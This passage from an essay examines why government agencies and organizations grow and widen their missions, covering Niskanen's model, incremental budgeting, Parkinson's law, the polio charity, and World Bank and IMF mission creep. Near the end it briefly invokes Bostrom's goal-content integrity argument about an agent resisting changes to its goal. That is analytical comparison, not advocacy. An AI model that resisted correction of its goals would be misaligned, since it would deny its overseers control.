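Johnson and Libecap's regressions should have picked up any gains from faster promotion within growing agencies, because people with similar qualifications would then have earned more in those agencies. But the regressions would have missed the gains of an official who built up one agency and then got a better job at another. Johnson and Libecap also mention a study by Grandjean that followed the same federal employees over time. Its results suggested that differences in earnings between agencies had little to do with changes in the agencies' size, although it covered only a few major agencies in the results it gave.

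Officials might also gain after they leave government. Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy*, an opinion piece, accepts that growth may not raise salaries much but argues that larger government creates better jobs outside it, because businesses pay former regulators more for their help when rules are more intrusive. The article offers no data on this. Johnson and Libecap do cite research suggesting that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, have a reason to file more complaints because litigation experience raises their later earnings.

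Even if this is correct, it explains only some kinds of growth. A regulator planning to move into industry benefits from complicated rules and many cases. A larger budget may help produce both, but the official has little reason to care about headcount for its own sake. A regulator hoping for a job with a particular company might also treat it leniently.

Johnson and Libecap put more weight on professional commitment. They allow that officials may seek expansion because they believe in what their agency produces, but the same commitment can lead officials to resist expansion. John Mumma, a wildlife biologist and regional forester in the US Forest Service, resisted the Bush administration's demands for more logging in the fifteen national forests he oversaw, and the government asked him to resign. Larger harvests had once gone along with larger budgets for the service, and Johnson and Libecap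 saw such resistance as a willingness to sacrifice both budgets and jobs.

### Officials whose pay does rise with size

In a later study, *Are bureaucrats really paid like bureaucrats?*, Boyle and Rademaker (2016) found a much stronger connection between growth and pay. They concluded that senior public servants earned more for expanding the organizations they managed. Boyle and Rademaker couldn't rule out an innocent explanation, since the head of a larger organization may provide more and better services or have a harder job. On balance, they thought the evidence fitted a reward for empire building better.

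In an earlier paper with the same title, Enikolopov (2011) found that city managers, the appointed officials who run a city's administration, earned more when their cities grew. This is only indirect evidence about budgets, because a city can grow without its government growing. The managers' pay did not rise when the growth came from shocks outside their control. It should have risen then too if they were using growth to take more for themselves, so Enikolopov concluded that employers were rewarding good performance.

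Boyle and Rademaker's result is closer to Niskanen's original assumption than anything in the federal data. It doesn't contradict Johnson and Libecap, who traced the weak link between expansion and pay to specific federal rules that other employers may not have. But an official who earns more after an expansion may have wanted the expansion for reasons other than pay.

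## How much of an agency's growth is its own doing?

However much money officials want, somebody else has to grant it. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found the passive sponsor in Niskanen's original model odd. Such a legislature would tell the agency the most it would pay for each level of output and let the agency choose, whereas in real budgeting the legislature makes the final choice. Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximizing official, but let the sponsor decide how the two sides bargain.

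### Buying by the unit

In Miller and Moe's version, a legislative committee pays a flat price for each unit and decides how many units to buy. They argue that a committee will probably use a simple rule like this when it can't work out an agency's full costs. When Congress was considering aircraft to support ground troops, for instance, it had a procurement price for each candidate ($4.6 million for the Harrier) and could order as many as it liked.

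Suppose the committee announces how many units it would buy at each price, and the agency head then quotes a price. The committee buys until another unit is worth no more than its price. With the figures from the original bureau example (a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25), the head can therefore sell Q units at a price of 200 − Q. The budget, Q(200 − Q), is largest at 100 units, where the price is 100 and happens to equal the average cost.

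So a head who must sell by the unit produces 100 units for 10,000, instead of 166.7 units for 19,444, despite wanting money as much as before. This output and budget match those of the competitive industry in Niskanen's example, and they leave the sponsor a net gain of 5,000.

The committee does better still if it hides its demand and makes the agency head first state how much the agency would supply at each possible price. At any price, more units mean a larger budget, so the head does best to promise as many units as the money will cover. The committee thereby learns the agency's true average cost. It then buys 83.3 units at 95.8 each, or 7,986 in total, and the last unit is worth exactly what it adds to the cost. The sponsor's net gain is 5,208. A head who wanted slack could have kept all of that gain by making an all-or-nothing offer.

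Miller and Moe also studied a private contractor who keeps whatever is left after costs, and they noted that the same algebra describes an official who wants slack. The table applies their formulas to the example.

| How the sponsor buys | Output and budget if the head maximizes the total budget | Output and budget if the head maximizes the discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a whole package | 166.7 for 19,444 | 83.3 for 13,194 |
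| Pays by the unit and reveals its demand | 100 for 10,000 | 50 for 7,500 |
| Pays by the unit and conceals its demand | 83.3 for 7,986 | 62.5 for 6,641 |

With these numbers, changing how the sponsor buys affects the budget more than changing what the head wants. A budget maximizer can even produce too little. If the sponsor's demand rises to a = 400 and the sponsor reveals this before buying by the unit, the head sells 200 units at 200 each, although the best output would be 216.7. The head has 15,000 of slack but no reason to cut the price to sell more, because that would bring in less money.

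This also complicates the case for handing the work to private firms. Under both ways of buying by the unit, a contractor produces less than a budget-maximizing agency, and in the example it produces too little. Miller and Moe thought competition between agencies was a better reform because the committee would learn more about costs from rival bids.

A committee may have trouble concealing its demand, because the agency learns something from each purchase about what the committee is willing to pay. An agency that has dealt with the same committee for twenty years has presumably learned a lot. Miller and Moe reply that the committee has advantages too. Its demand changes as members leave and voters' concerns shift, whereas anyone can guess that a budget-maximizing official wants a larger budget. The committee also sets the procedure and decides what information the agency must submit. Miller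 and Moe conclude that a legislature that keeps paying for an oversized agency is being outmaneuvered, but could prevent it.

I find this convincing for aircraft but much less so for agencies whose output nobody can count. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson remarked that even conceptualizing the State Department's output is "mind-boggling". A committee can't name a price for a unit of diplomacy, so it may have to consider something close to a whole package.

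### Committees that want a large agency

Niskanen justified his passive sponsor by arguing that legislators who badly want a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and the committee then presents the full legislature with a single proposal to accept or reject. He left this out of his formal model, so Miller and Moe added it.

They divided the legislature into three equal groups, each of which pays a third of the cost. The group that wants the agency's output most runs the committee but needs the middle group's votes. In their most lopsided case, this high-demand group values the first unit twice as much as the middle group does, and the third group doesn't value it at all. If the committee reveals its demand, a budget-maximizing agency produces 166.7 units for 19,444, as in the original model. The high-demand group gains 11,111, the middle group breaks even and the third group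 loses 11,111.

Concealing demand would not help the legislature here. On the same figures, the committee's preferred output is 216.7 units, so it buys the most the middle group will accept, which is again 166.7. The agency head gets the largest possible budget, but the committee would have pressed for that much anyway. Someone who saw only the budget might blame the agency head for a result the legislature produced by choosing who sat on the committee.

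How often this happens is uncertain. Miller and Moe cite research describing Congress's appropriations committees as frugal watchdogs, which doesn't fit Niskanen's account. They also cite some evidence that legislators with a strong demand for particular services had become more successful at getting seats on the relevant subcommittees in the decade or so before they wrote.

### What the budget figures can and can't tell us

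In the original model, a budget-constrained agency's budget falls when its costs rise, a prediction researchers can check without knowing what anyone wants. The agency already has the largest budget its costs allow, so if those costs rise, it must promise less output, and the sponsor will pay less in total. In the example, raising c from 75 to 90 cuts output from 166.7 units to 146.7 and the budget from 19,444 to 18,578.

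If Niskanen was right, demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that a higher price reduces purchases so much that total spending falls. The estimates economists had published by 1981 did not support this prediction or a related one about how public agencies' demand for labour responds to wages.

This counts against the joint assumption that officials maximize their budgets and sponsors are passive, but it doesn't show which part is wrong. It also applies mainly to budget-constrained agencies, since an agency with slack can absorb higher costs without changing its output or budget.

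Other researchers tried to explain the growth of government as a whole. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), a chapter on quantitative studies, reports that by the 1970s public sectors accounted for more than half of the gross national product in many Western democracies. Kiewiet cites a 1977 analysis in which the economist Thomas Borcherding regressed government growth on measures of income, wealth and population. Borcherding concluded that increases in public demand could account for only about half of the growth.

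We can't use the regression to estimate how much of the growth officials caused. The unexplained half includes the effects of everything Borcherding left out or measured badly, such as lobbying by the people who receive the services and committees that want more than the legislature does. The explained half may also include officials' influence, since their promotional work may have raised public demand.

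Some large budgets are like that of Friedman's Abe, who had to spend nearly all his money on paper. Wilson notes that the US government paid out $54 billion in social insurance in 1971, most of it to beneficiaries, while the Social Security Administration employed only 73,000 people, many on routine work.

### Post offices and armies

Wilson objected that theories such as Niskanen's leave out too much about what an agency does and what citizens and legislators want from it. His history of American agencies shows that federal civilian employment in the executive branch rose from 4,837 in 1816 to 36,672 in 1861. The Post Office accounted for 86 percent of the increase, because a growing population sent more letters. By 1901 the country had nearly 77,000 post offices.

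Postal officials did care about their own position. John Wanamaker, a businessman who became Postmaster General, wanted to decentralize the department under 26 regional supervisors. His assistants in Washington were unenthusiastic because the plan would have reduced their authority, and Congress refused to endorse it. But the assistants were defending their authority over a department that was growing for other reasons.

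The army is stronger evidence against the idea that agencies drive their own growth, because political leaders repeatedly cut its size. More than two million men served on the Union side in the Civil War, but Congress later authorized a peacetime army of about 27,000. After the Second World War, the army shrank from over eight million men to about half a million. Wilson concluded that political leaders alone determined the size of the American military from the Revolution to 1950.

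Wilson thought that presidents continued to set total defence spending after 1950. Truman allotted it a third of the federal budget, and Eisenhower capped it at 10 percent of gross national product. The army had more than 200 manoeuvre battalions in 1955, 174 in 1965, 217 at the height of the Vietnam War and 138 in 1972. The navy shrank from over 1,000 ships to 700 over roughly the same period.

The ship counts are weaker evidence than the earlier demobilizations. Wilson concedes that each weapon had become more expensive, and a service that wanted money might willingly trade three cheap ships for one expensive one. He also says that rivalry between the services often decided how they divided the money. So military officers may have competed hard for budgets within a total they didn't control.

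### Budgets that start from last year's figure

The way legislatures prepare budgets can also produce growth. Nobody has time to reconsider every programme every year, so officials and legislators usually take last year's budget as given and argue about the change. The best-known formal model of this practice, called incremental budgeting, is Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky's *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). In its simplest version, an agency asks for a roughly constant multiple of last year's appropriation, and Congress grants a roughly constant share of the request. Random events change both figures slightly.

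Suppose an agency always asks for 10 percent more than it received last year, and Congress always grants 96 percent of the request. The budget then grows by 5.6 percent a year and doubles in about thirteen years, even if nobody proposed doubling it. If Congress granted only 90 percent of each request, the budget would shrink by 1 percent a year.

The growth therefore depends on the habits of both the agency and Congress, and each side's habits may depend on the other's. An agency might ask for 10 percent more because it expects a cut, and Congress might cut because it expects agencies to ask for too much. The formula can predict next year's budget quite well, but it doesn't show whether the agency or Congress is responsible for it.

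The habits also don't last forever. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process*, noted that the traditional theory had been unusually successful and relied on agencies and legislators having stable roles. By then, however, researchers were reconsidering the influence of political parties, and descriptive studies suggested that the roles had changed considerably. The army's demobilizations are an extreme case, in which the sponsor refused to treat last year's budget as a starting point.

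Rules about unspent money give a cleaner test, because some agencies face different rules for similar work. Most US federal agencies lose money that they haven't committed by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, which is almost 9 percent of the annual total.

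A rush to spend late in the year isn't necessarily wasteful. A careful manager might hold back money in case something breaks, then spend it on useful things as the year ends. But Liebman and Mahoney also found that information technology projects begun at the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. In an earlier version of the paper (2013), they estimated that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to receive a rating below the central value.

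One federal agency could carry unused money for information technology into the next year. Its spending on these projects didn't spike at year-end, and their quality didn't drop. This is close to an ideal comparison, since the agency did similar work under a different rule. But it is only one agency, and it may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the rule. Using a model of how agencies spend over the year, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that letting agencies carry money over could produce welfare gains of up to 13 percent. Less generous versions of the policy could achieve much of that gain.

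The results don't show whether the rule also makes budgets grow over time. For that to happen, sponsors would also have to give larger grants later to agencies that spend everything, or punish those that return money. Many managers believe sponsors do this, but the year-end figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### Fewer ships and more officials

The best-known figures on bureaucratic growth come from a satirical essay that the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson published in The Economist in 1955. Parkinson's law holds that work expands to fill the time available for it, so the number of officials in an office may have little to do with how much work there is. His main example was the Admiralty, the department that ran Britain's navy.

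| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Naval officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The Admiralty had about 14 officials for every thousand sailors in 1914 and about 36 in 1928. One of Parkinson's two explanations is that officials want subordinates but not rivals. An official who feels overworked could share the job with a colleague, but the colleague would then compete for the next promotion. Asking for two assistants is safer, because each will keep the other in check.

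The other mechanism is that officials make work for each other. The assistants write memos that their superior has to correct, and they consult each other about matters that one person used to settle alone. Everyone is busy, so when the assistants ask for assistants of their own, they can honestly say they have too much to do. This mechanism doesn't require anyone to be ambitious or lazy.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but we can't tell from the Admiralty figures how much either contributed. The number of capital ships is a poor measure of the navy's work. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain's battleships, but the navy still had 100,000 men to pay, feed and train. By 1928 it also had aircraft carriers, and more complicated equipment may need more designers and administrators on shore.

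The dates also complicate the comparison, because a world war fell between them and the Admiralty needed more staff to fight it. If some of them stayed afterwards because each peacetime budget started from the one before, incremental budgeting would explain part of the increase. To know how much, we would need figures for every year and a record of who did what. We would also need to know why the Treasury kept paying, which Parkinson's two mechanisms do not explain.

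### Counting the agencies that closed

Selection can produce a lot of apparent growth. Imagine 100 agencies with 100 staff each. Every year, each agency is equally likely to gain or lose 20 people, and any agency that falls to 60 closes. After two years, we would expect 25 agencies to have 140 staff, 50 to have 100, and 25 to have closed. The 75 survivors would average about 113 staff, although none of them sought growth.

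After four years, about 62 agencies would remain, with an average of 124 staff. Someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that a typical agency had grown by nearly a quarter. If we include the closed agencies at their final size of 60, the average is 100 again.

However, selection can't explain why government as a whole grows. In the example, the agencies' total staff falls from 10,000 to about 7,750 over four years. When the total rises, either existing agencies really have grown or somebody has founded new ones.

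How much selection matters depends partly on how many agencies close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. By then the departments he studied contained 394 agencies, so most of the increase came from newly created agencies.

David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He found that 62 percent of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by 1997.

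The two studies differ mainly because Kaufman began with agencies that already existed in 1923. Many had survived their riskiest early years, and his count missed agencies such as one founded in 1933 and abolished in 1945. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his count included short-lived ones. He also included agencies outside the executive departments. Both percentages depend on whether a case like the Civil Aeronautics Board, much of whose work continued elsewhere, counts as a death.

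Even a high closure rate would not produce the pattern in the toy example unless small or shrinking agencies were more likely to close. Lewis found that political turnover was an important cause of termination. An agency is in danger when opponents of its creators take power, and those opponents may dislike a large agency at least as much as a small one.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which President Kennedy established in 1961, is a recent example. It had more than 10,000 staff and managed over $40 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. The second Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes in early 2025, and on 1 July the State Department took over the remaining foreign aid. A list of current federal agencies would therefore omit one that had a large budget when its opponents took office but was not protected by it.

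## Why do narrow missions widen?

USAID lost its programmes when its opponents took power, whereas the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis faced closure because it had largely succeeded. Its leaders kept it open by choosing new work. Other bodies have widened their missions without finishing the original job, sometimes because their leaders wanted to and sometimes because a powerful sponsor wanted them to.

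### The polio charity after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the foundation in January 1938 to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, and chose his former law partner Basil O'Connor to run it. The foundation paid for virus research, trained health workers and helped patients with their medical bills. It had 3,100 county chapters and relied on small gifts from tens of millions of Americans. Contributions exceeded $64 million in 1954.

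O'Connor began to plan for success in 1951, when Jonas Salk started developing a vaccine with a grant from the foundation. Baghdady and Maddock write that O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors, about to see his automobile "declared obsolete". He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next.

Glasser commissioned opinion research before choosing a disease. Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The surveys suggested that supporters would probably accept a new cause if the foundation kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. One of the Columbia researchers, David Sills, published a book on the foundation, *The Volunteers*, in 1957. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation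 ultimately had to ask what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done.

Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people of every class in every region, because this suited "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base". He found 16 problems that needed urgent attention and narrowed them to a short list that included old age, mental illness, arthritis and birth defects.

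O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues met in the Bahamas in November 1956 to decide which health problems to take on. Glasser considered the health of old people a huge public concern, but O'Connor doubted that it would interest the chapters or offer a clear path for research. They also struggled to think of useful work for volunteers in mental health. Arthritis and birth defects seemed a better fit, because both could disable children and called for rehabilitation like that for polio.

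In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would be a "flexible force" against disease. It would continue with polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. The announcement did not stop the decline in donations, which had begun soon after the vaccine's success and lasted ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, owing hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor ended the aid to polio patients in 1960, and many volunteers left.

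Donations began to recover only after the foundation narrowed its mission again. In 1964 it left arthritis to a reorganized charity for that disease and concentrated on birth defects, and the next year's campaign brought the first increase in a decade. Donations didn't regain their 1954 level until the 1980s.

The mission later widened more gradually. In the March of Dimes history of the charity, David Rose explains that staff came to see birth defects as inseparable from the circumstances of pregnancy. Virginia Apgar, a doctor who joined in 1959, drew attention to premature birth as early as 1960. By the 1970s the charity was working on premature birth and low birthweight, and it added prematurity to its formal mission in 2005. Its leaders and staff started all these changes, while its sponsors, the donors, had mostly been reluctant to pay for the first.

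### From rebuilding Europe to conquering poverty

Governments agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 to create the World Bank to lend for postwar reconstruction and for development. Its first loan, in 1947, was $250 million to France. The United States soon began paying for European reconstruction through the much larger Marshall Plan, so the bank turned to development, especially power and transport projects in poorer countries. In 1960 its members added the International Development Association, which lends to the poorest countries on easy terms.

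Under Robert McNamara, who led the World Bank from 1968 to 1981, annual lending rose from about $1 billion to more than $12 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and the bank did more in farming, education and health. In the 1980s it also lent in return for changes in economic policy. Multinational Monitor's *Programmed to Fail* describes how James Wolfensohn, who became president in 1995, tried to make eliminating poverty the bank's central mission while promoting good governance and environmental protection.

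Jessica Einhorn, who retired as a World Bank managing director in 1998, argued in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001) that the bank's mission had become too complex for anyone to manage. An article in the Global Policy Forum archive quotes her complaint that the bank had replaced its "operational mission" with "an unachievable vision" of conquering global poverty. In 2006, according to the economists' network IDEAs, she called for an end to the bank's main lending arm, so that the bank would stop lending to middle-income countries and concentrate on those with little access to private credit.

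It is hard to say whether the bank's staff or its members were responsible for its expansion. McNamara and Wolfensohn had their own ambitions, but the Marshall Plan had already taken over much of the bank's original job. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) blamed a "proliferation of goals" partly on disagreement about the bank's basic purpose and weak governance by its members. Governments that disagree about what a bank is for may find it easier to adopt all their preferred goals than to choose between them.

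### Mission creep or mission push at the IMF?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), also created at Bretton Woods, was meant to oversee a system of stable exchange rates and lend to members that ran short of foreign currency. Its founding articles did not provide for conditions on its loans. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) traces how conditions accumulated, using the letters of intent in which borrowing governments state what they promise in return for a loan. Peru's agreements illustrate the change.

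| Year | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 2 pages | No explicit performance criteria |
| 1963 | 6 pages | Fiscal and monetary targets; bans on exchange restrictions and multiple exchange rates |
| 1993 | 13 pages | The earlier types, plus reserve targets, debt limits, trade liberalization, privatization and changes to labour law |

The United States started the process by vetoing loans until the IMF agreed to demand substantive guarantees from borrowers. It also forbade lending to countries that received Marshall Plan money. Members drew nothing from the fund in 1950. Babb and Buira suggest that the young organization then had to find a role to survive. It found one largely in Latin America, where it could set standard fiscal and monetary targets that were easy to measure and had American support.

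In the 1970s the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and many developing countries could borrow from private banks instead. The IMF was so short of borrowers that it softened some conditions, but it also began requiring borrowers to keep up payments to private creditors. Babb and Buira examined letters from six Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that avoiding payment arrears was a formal condition in less than 20 percent of those from 1972 to 1981 and nearly 80 percent of those from 1982 to 1996. The requirement helped the banks get their money back and gave the IMF extra finance for its programmes and more authority over borrowers.

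From the 1980s the IMF also demanded "structural" reforms, such as privatization, which are harder to reverse than a temporary spending limit. The average programme had 2 formal conditions of this kind in 1987, 16 in 1997 and 12 in 1999. During the Asian financial crisis, South Korea's programmes came to include 94 structural commitments and Indonesia's 140.

Babb and Buira call this latest expansion "mission push", meaning that the IMF's most powerful member, the United States, pressed it to take on more work. In 1985 Treasury Secretary James Baker asked the IMF and World Bank to promote freer markets. A later administration pressed for a change to the IMF's articles that would let the IMF require borrowers to remove capital controls. By 2004 the IMF's conditions also covered money laundering and terrorist financing. Its economists had no obvious expertise in these areas, so the staff presumably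 did not choose this work themselves.

The evidence is circumstantial, because the IMF's internal discussions were not public. Babb and Buira also mention in a footnote that IMF staff proposed many structural conditions to the board in the 1980s, and that representatives of developing countries fiercely resisted them at first. The staff may have been doing what the Treasury wanted, but they may also have wanted the conditions themselves. Either way, they gained from the change, because governments increasingly had to carry out reforms before receiving a loan, and staff had more say over whether a government that missed its targets would still get its money.

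Some senior IMF figures opposed the expansion. Joseph Gold, the long-time head of its legal department, denied that promoting growth gave the IMF jurisdiction over economic growth. The IMF's authority over borrowers expanded while its resources fell from 14 percent of world imports in 1970 to under 3 percent in the early 2000s, so its budget alone would not show most of this expansion.

### A refugee agency and people who are not refugees

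The UN refugee agency began work in 1951 with a budget of $300,000 and a three-year mandate. Its job was to protect people who had fled their country for fear of persecution, and the 1951 refugee convention covered only people displaced by events before that year. Governments removed the convention's date limit through a protocol in 1967, and the UN General Assembly removed the time limit on the agency's mandate in 2003. The agency now spends billions of dollars a year.

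Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an earthquake or a rising sea does not make someone a refugee. But the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) had camps, supplies and experienced staff, and it joined the relief effort after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the request of the UN Secretary-General. The political scientist Nina Hall studied the agency's later move towards climate change in *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change* (2016). António Guterres, who led the agency from 2005 to 2015, campaigned for more attention to people displaced by climate change. In 2011 member governments declined to give the agency a larger standing role in protecting people after natural disasters. The agency therefore entered disaster relief because the Secretary-General asked it to, while its own leader tried to extend its mission to climate displacement and got less than he wanted.

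### The US Treasury complains of mission creep

In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the IMF and World Bank to give up what he called "sprawling and unfocused agendas" (Axios, *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank*, 2025). He thought the IMF's work on climate, gender and social issues was crowding out its economic work (Fitzgerald, *Reforms needed at IMF and World Bank, US Treasury Secretary says*, 2025). He accused the World Bank of half-hearted reform, but was pleased that it was considering ending its ban on financing nuclear energy.

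Some evidence supported him. *Global Governance Unbound* (2024) used software to sort the text of 3,571 IMF research papers from 2004 to 2018 into topics, and found that their scope had widened moderately, especially after 2015. The total amount of text stayed roughly constant, so new topics left less room for old ones. But no single climate topic reached 1 percent of the text in any year, and no gender topic reached 3 percent, so it would take a great many such topics to crowd out the IMF's main work.

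The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2025 Wrap-up* (2025) accused the leaders of the IMF and the World Bank of responding with self-censorship on climate and gender. *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, “Staying True” Cannot Mean Standing Still*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that the two institutions need to adapt. By April 2026, Bessent said of the IMF, "I think we are very aligned now." GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF later decided to merge its climate and gender units into a broader economic policy department and remove some issues from its work programme. The United States has about 16 percent of the IMF's votes, and major decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone.

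The World Bank ended its ban on funding nuclear power in June 2025. Down To Earth's *WB-IMF Spring meetings* (2026) describes the bank's shift from climate to jobs, productivity and private investment, although Bessent still called its climate plan "nonsensical". The new agenda isn't obviously narrower, since it includes plans to bring electricity to 300 million Africans, improve water security for a billion people and double yearly investment in agribusiness to $9 billion.

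Bessent wanted additions too. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports that, around the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, he called for the bank to finance oil and gas exploration and support deep-sea mining. He also wanted the IMF to do more analysis of global economic imbalances, and the Treasury promised money for a new nuclear energy fund. Some of this may be useful, but deep-sea mining has little to do with the bank's original purpose of postwar reconstruction. A sponsor that complains of mission creep may object only because it would prefer different additions.

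The IMF's response fits Babb and Buira's emphasis on American power, but it fits less well with the prediction in *Global Governance Unbound* that staff and beneficiaries would defend expansion, making it hard to reverse. Still, staff in a merged unit can continue much the same work. The IMF had previously claimed to have changed, when it said it no longer imposed its old loan conditions. In *IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space, 1985-2014*, Kentikelenis, King and Stubbs (2016) checked this claim against 55,465 conditions and found little evidence of a fundamental change.

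### How one task leads to another

Success left the polio charity with much less to do in 1955, but it still had its chapters, researchers and fundraisers, and assembling them again would have taken years. This gives even a selfless manager a reason to look for new work. That work has to suit the existing staff and donors, who may not be the right people for the most important problem.

A mission can also widen because the original task depends on something outside it. The charity took up prenatal care because it wanted to prevent birth defects. After the Asian crisis, IMF staff decided that markets couldn't work efficiently without sound bankruptcy laws and bank supervision, so they began asking for those too. This kind of widening may serve the mission very well, and one test is whether the original work would suffer without the addition. But almost everything depends on something else,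 so a bank that wants to reduce poverty can find a reason to get involved in schools, courts and roads. This is roughly how it arrives at the vision Einhorn considered unachievable.

Vague mandates make such extensions easier to defend. The IMF's articles mention high employment and the development of members' productive resources, and its managers used this language to justify structural reforms. But Jacques Polak, who had devised the IMF's original approach to lending, pointed out that its listed purposes did not include promoting the worldwide flow of capital. The articles had protected governments' right to control capital flows.

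Crises bring offers of money and urgent requests for help, often before anyone has settled whose job it is to respond. People hit by a tsunami need relief before anyone can review the refugee agency's mandate. Once the agency has done the work, it can cite that experience the next time. Donors can also widen a mission without a crisis by paying for a special fund, as the Treasury is doing for nuclear energy. The organization then has a new activity that its general budget didn't have to pay for, and staff with a reason to keep it.

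### Michels, Merton and the survival of the organization

The sociologist Robert Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party before the First World War. The party wanted to transform society and needed an organization to do so. Over time it acquired paid officials, newspapers and funds, all of which it could lose in a confrontation with the state. Its leaders became cautious and came to put the party's safety ahead of transforming society.

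Merton described officials who became attached to rules, while Michels described leaders who became attached to the organization itself. When circumstances change, Merton's officials may keep following established methods that are no longer useful, whereas Michels's leaders may abandon those methods, and even the mission, if that helps the organization survive.

Both kinds of attachment appear in the polio charity. O'Connor changed its mission to preserve it, while many local chapters still saw themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation" and resisted his reforms. Merton's account also fits the economics commentator Martin Wolf's criticism of the World Bank. In *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank* (The Globalist, 2004), he argued that the bank's worst flaw was its commitment to lending almost regardless of conditions in the borrowing country. Because money was what it had to offer, the bank could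 hardly admit that money often made little difference. If he is right, lending had become an end in itself, and the growth in loans under McNamara partly reflected that problem.

### The organizations nobody writes about

These four cases can show how missions widen but not how often. Researchers choose organizations like these because they changed in interesting ways and still exist to open their archives. Few people have a reason to commission a history of a charity that finished its work and closed, or to study a regulator that has done the same job since 1950.

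Selection may also favour organizations that change. In a 2024 post on Econlib, an economics site, Kevin Corcoran borrows an argument from the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay that institutions that care most about survival will gradually crowd out those that care most about doing good. When a problem shrinks, groups that insist it is worse than ever replace those that scale back. If this is right, old charities will tend to be good at survival even if most founders would happily have closed theirs.

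A commenter on the post objected that charities also have to persuade donors, and guessed that few charities still raise money for smallpox. The polio charity's ten years of falling income support the objection, since its famous name and large volunteer network didn't persuade people to give to a cause they found confusing. A study of charities, modeled on Lewis's study of federal agencies, could show which pressure is stronger if it recorded what each charity did when its original problem shrank.

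### Did the polio charity protect its goal?

Even one well-documented case can count against the idea that organizations behave like agents with a fixed final goal. An agent that wanted only to defeat polio would try to survive for that purpose and, by Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity, would resist changing its goal to fighting birth defects.

An organization that cared only about fighting polio would still have had plenty to do in 1958. In April 1959, O'Connor himself called it "a national disgrace" that 98 million Americans, four in seven, had not had a single dose of Salk's vaccine (*People fail to take Salk vaccine shots*, Washburn Review, 1959). The disease also remained common abroad. The foundation could have concentrated on vaccination at home, fought polio overseas, or given its money to someone who would do either.

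The foundation continued to support polio research and promote vaccination. But its leaders were looking for another problem years before they had finished with polio, and they chose it partly for its appeal to volunteers and small donors. O'Connor compared the foundation to General Motors, which doesn't exist for the sake of one car model and so replaces a model when it becomes obsolete. He was treating polio as one product of an organization that should be preserved.

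However, the foundation's real goal may always have been broader than polio. Rose presents the move to birth defects as part of a continued concern with disabilities in infancy and childhood. If that was the goal, fighting polio was only a means to it, and switching to another after 1955 was sensible. The foundation had funded general research on viruses and cells, and O'Connor thought it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to throw away its experience. The decision to give up arthritis in 1964 also suggests that he cared about more than the organization's size.

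I think this reply plausibly describes what some of the foundation's leaders cared about, but it is a weak account of the foundation's mission. The original mission named polio, and donors thought they were paying to defeat it. Rose himself calls birth defects "wholly new territory". The leaders also seriously considered old age, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed concern for children. A goal as broad as improving public health would cover every option on Glasser's list, but almost any medical charity could then change its work completely without changing its goal. To be convincing, the reply would need evidence from before the vaccine that supporters and staff saw polio as one example of a larger cause.

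The aims of the foundation's members help explain its behaviour. O'Connor said he had never been a "public do-gooder" but had started to enjoy the work. Glasser was a child-welfare activist, and many volunteers valued being useful in their own communities. The foundation could still serve all these aims after polio, so its members had good reason to keep it going even if that meant giving up the mission that had brought them together.

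## When do organizations seek resources for the mission, and when do they refuse them?

The polio charity's leaders went looking for new work, but organizations also expand because their existing work depends on something they don't control. A steel mill that runs out of iron ore has to stop, so its managers have a reason to stockpile ore, and perhaps to buy a mine, whether or not its owners want growth. The sociologist James Thompson built a theory on this kind of reasoning in *Organizations in Action* (1967). His theory is closer to the argument about the chess robot than anything else in the study of organizations.

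### Mines and bankers

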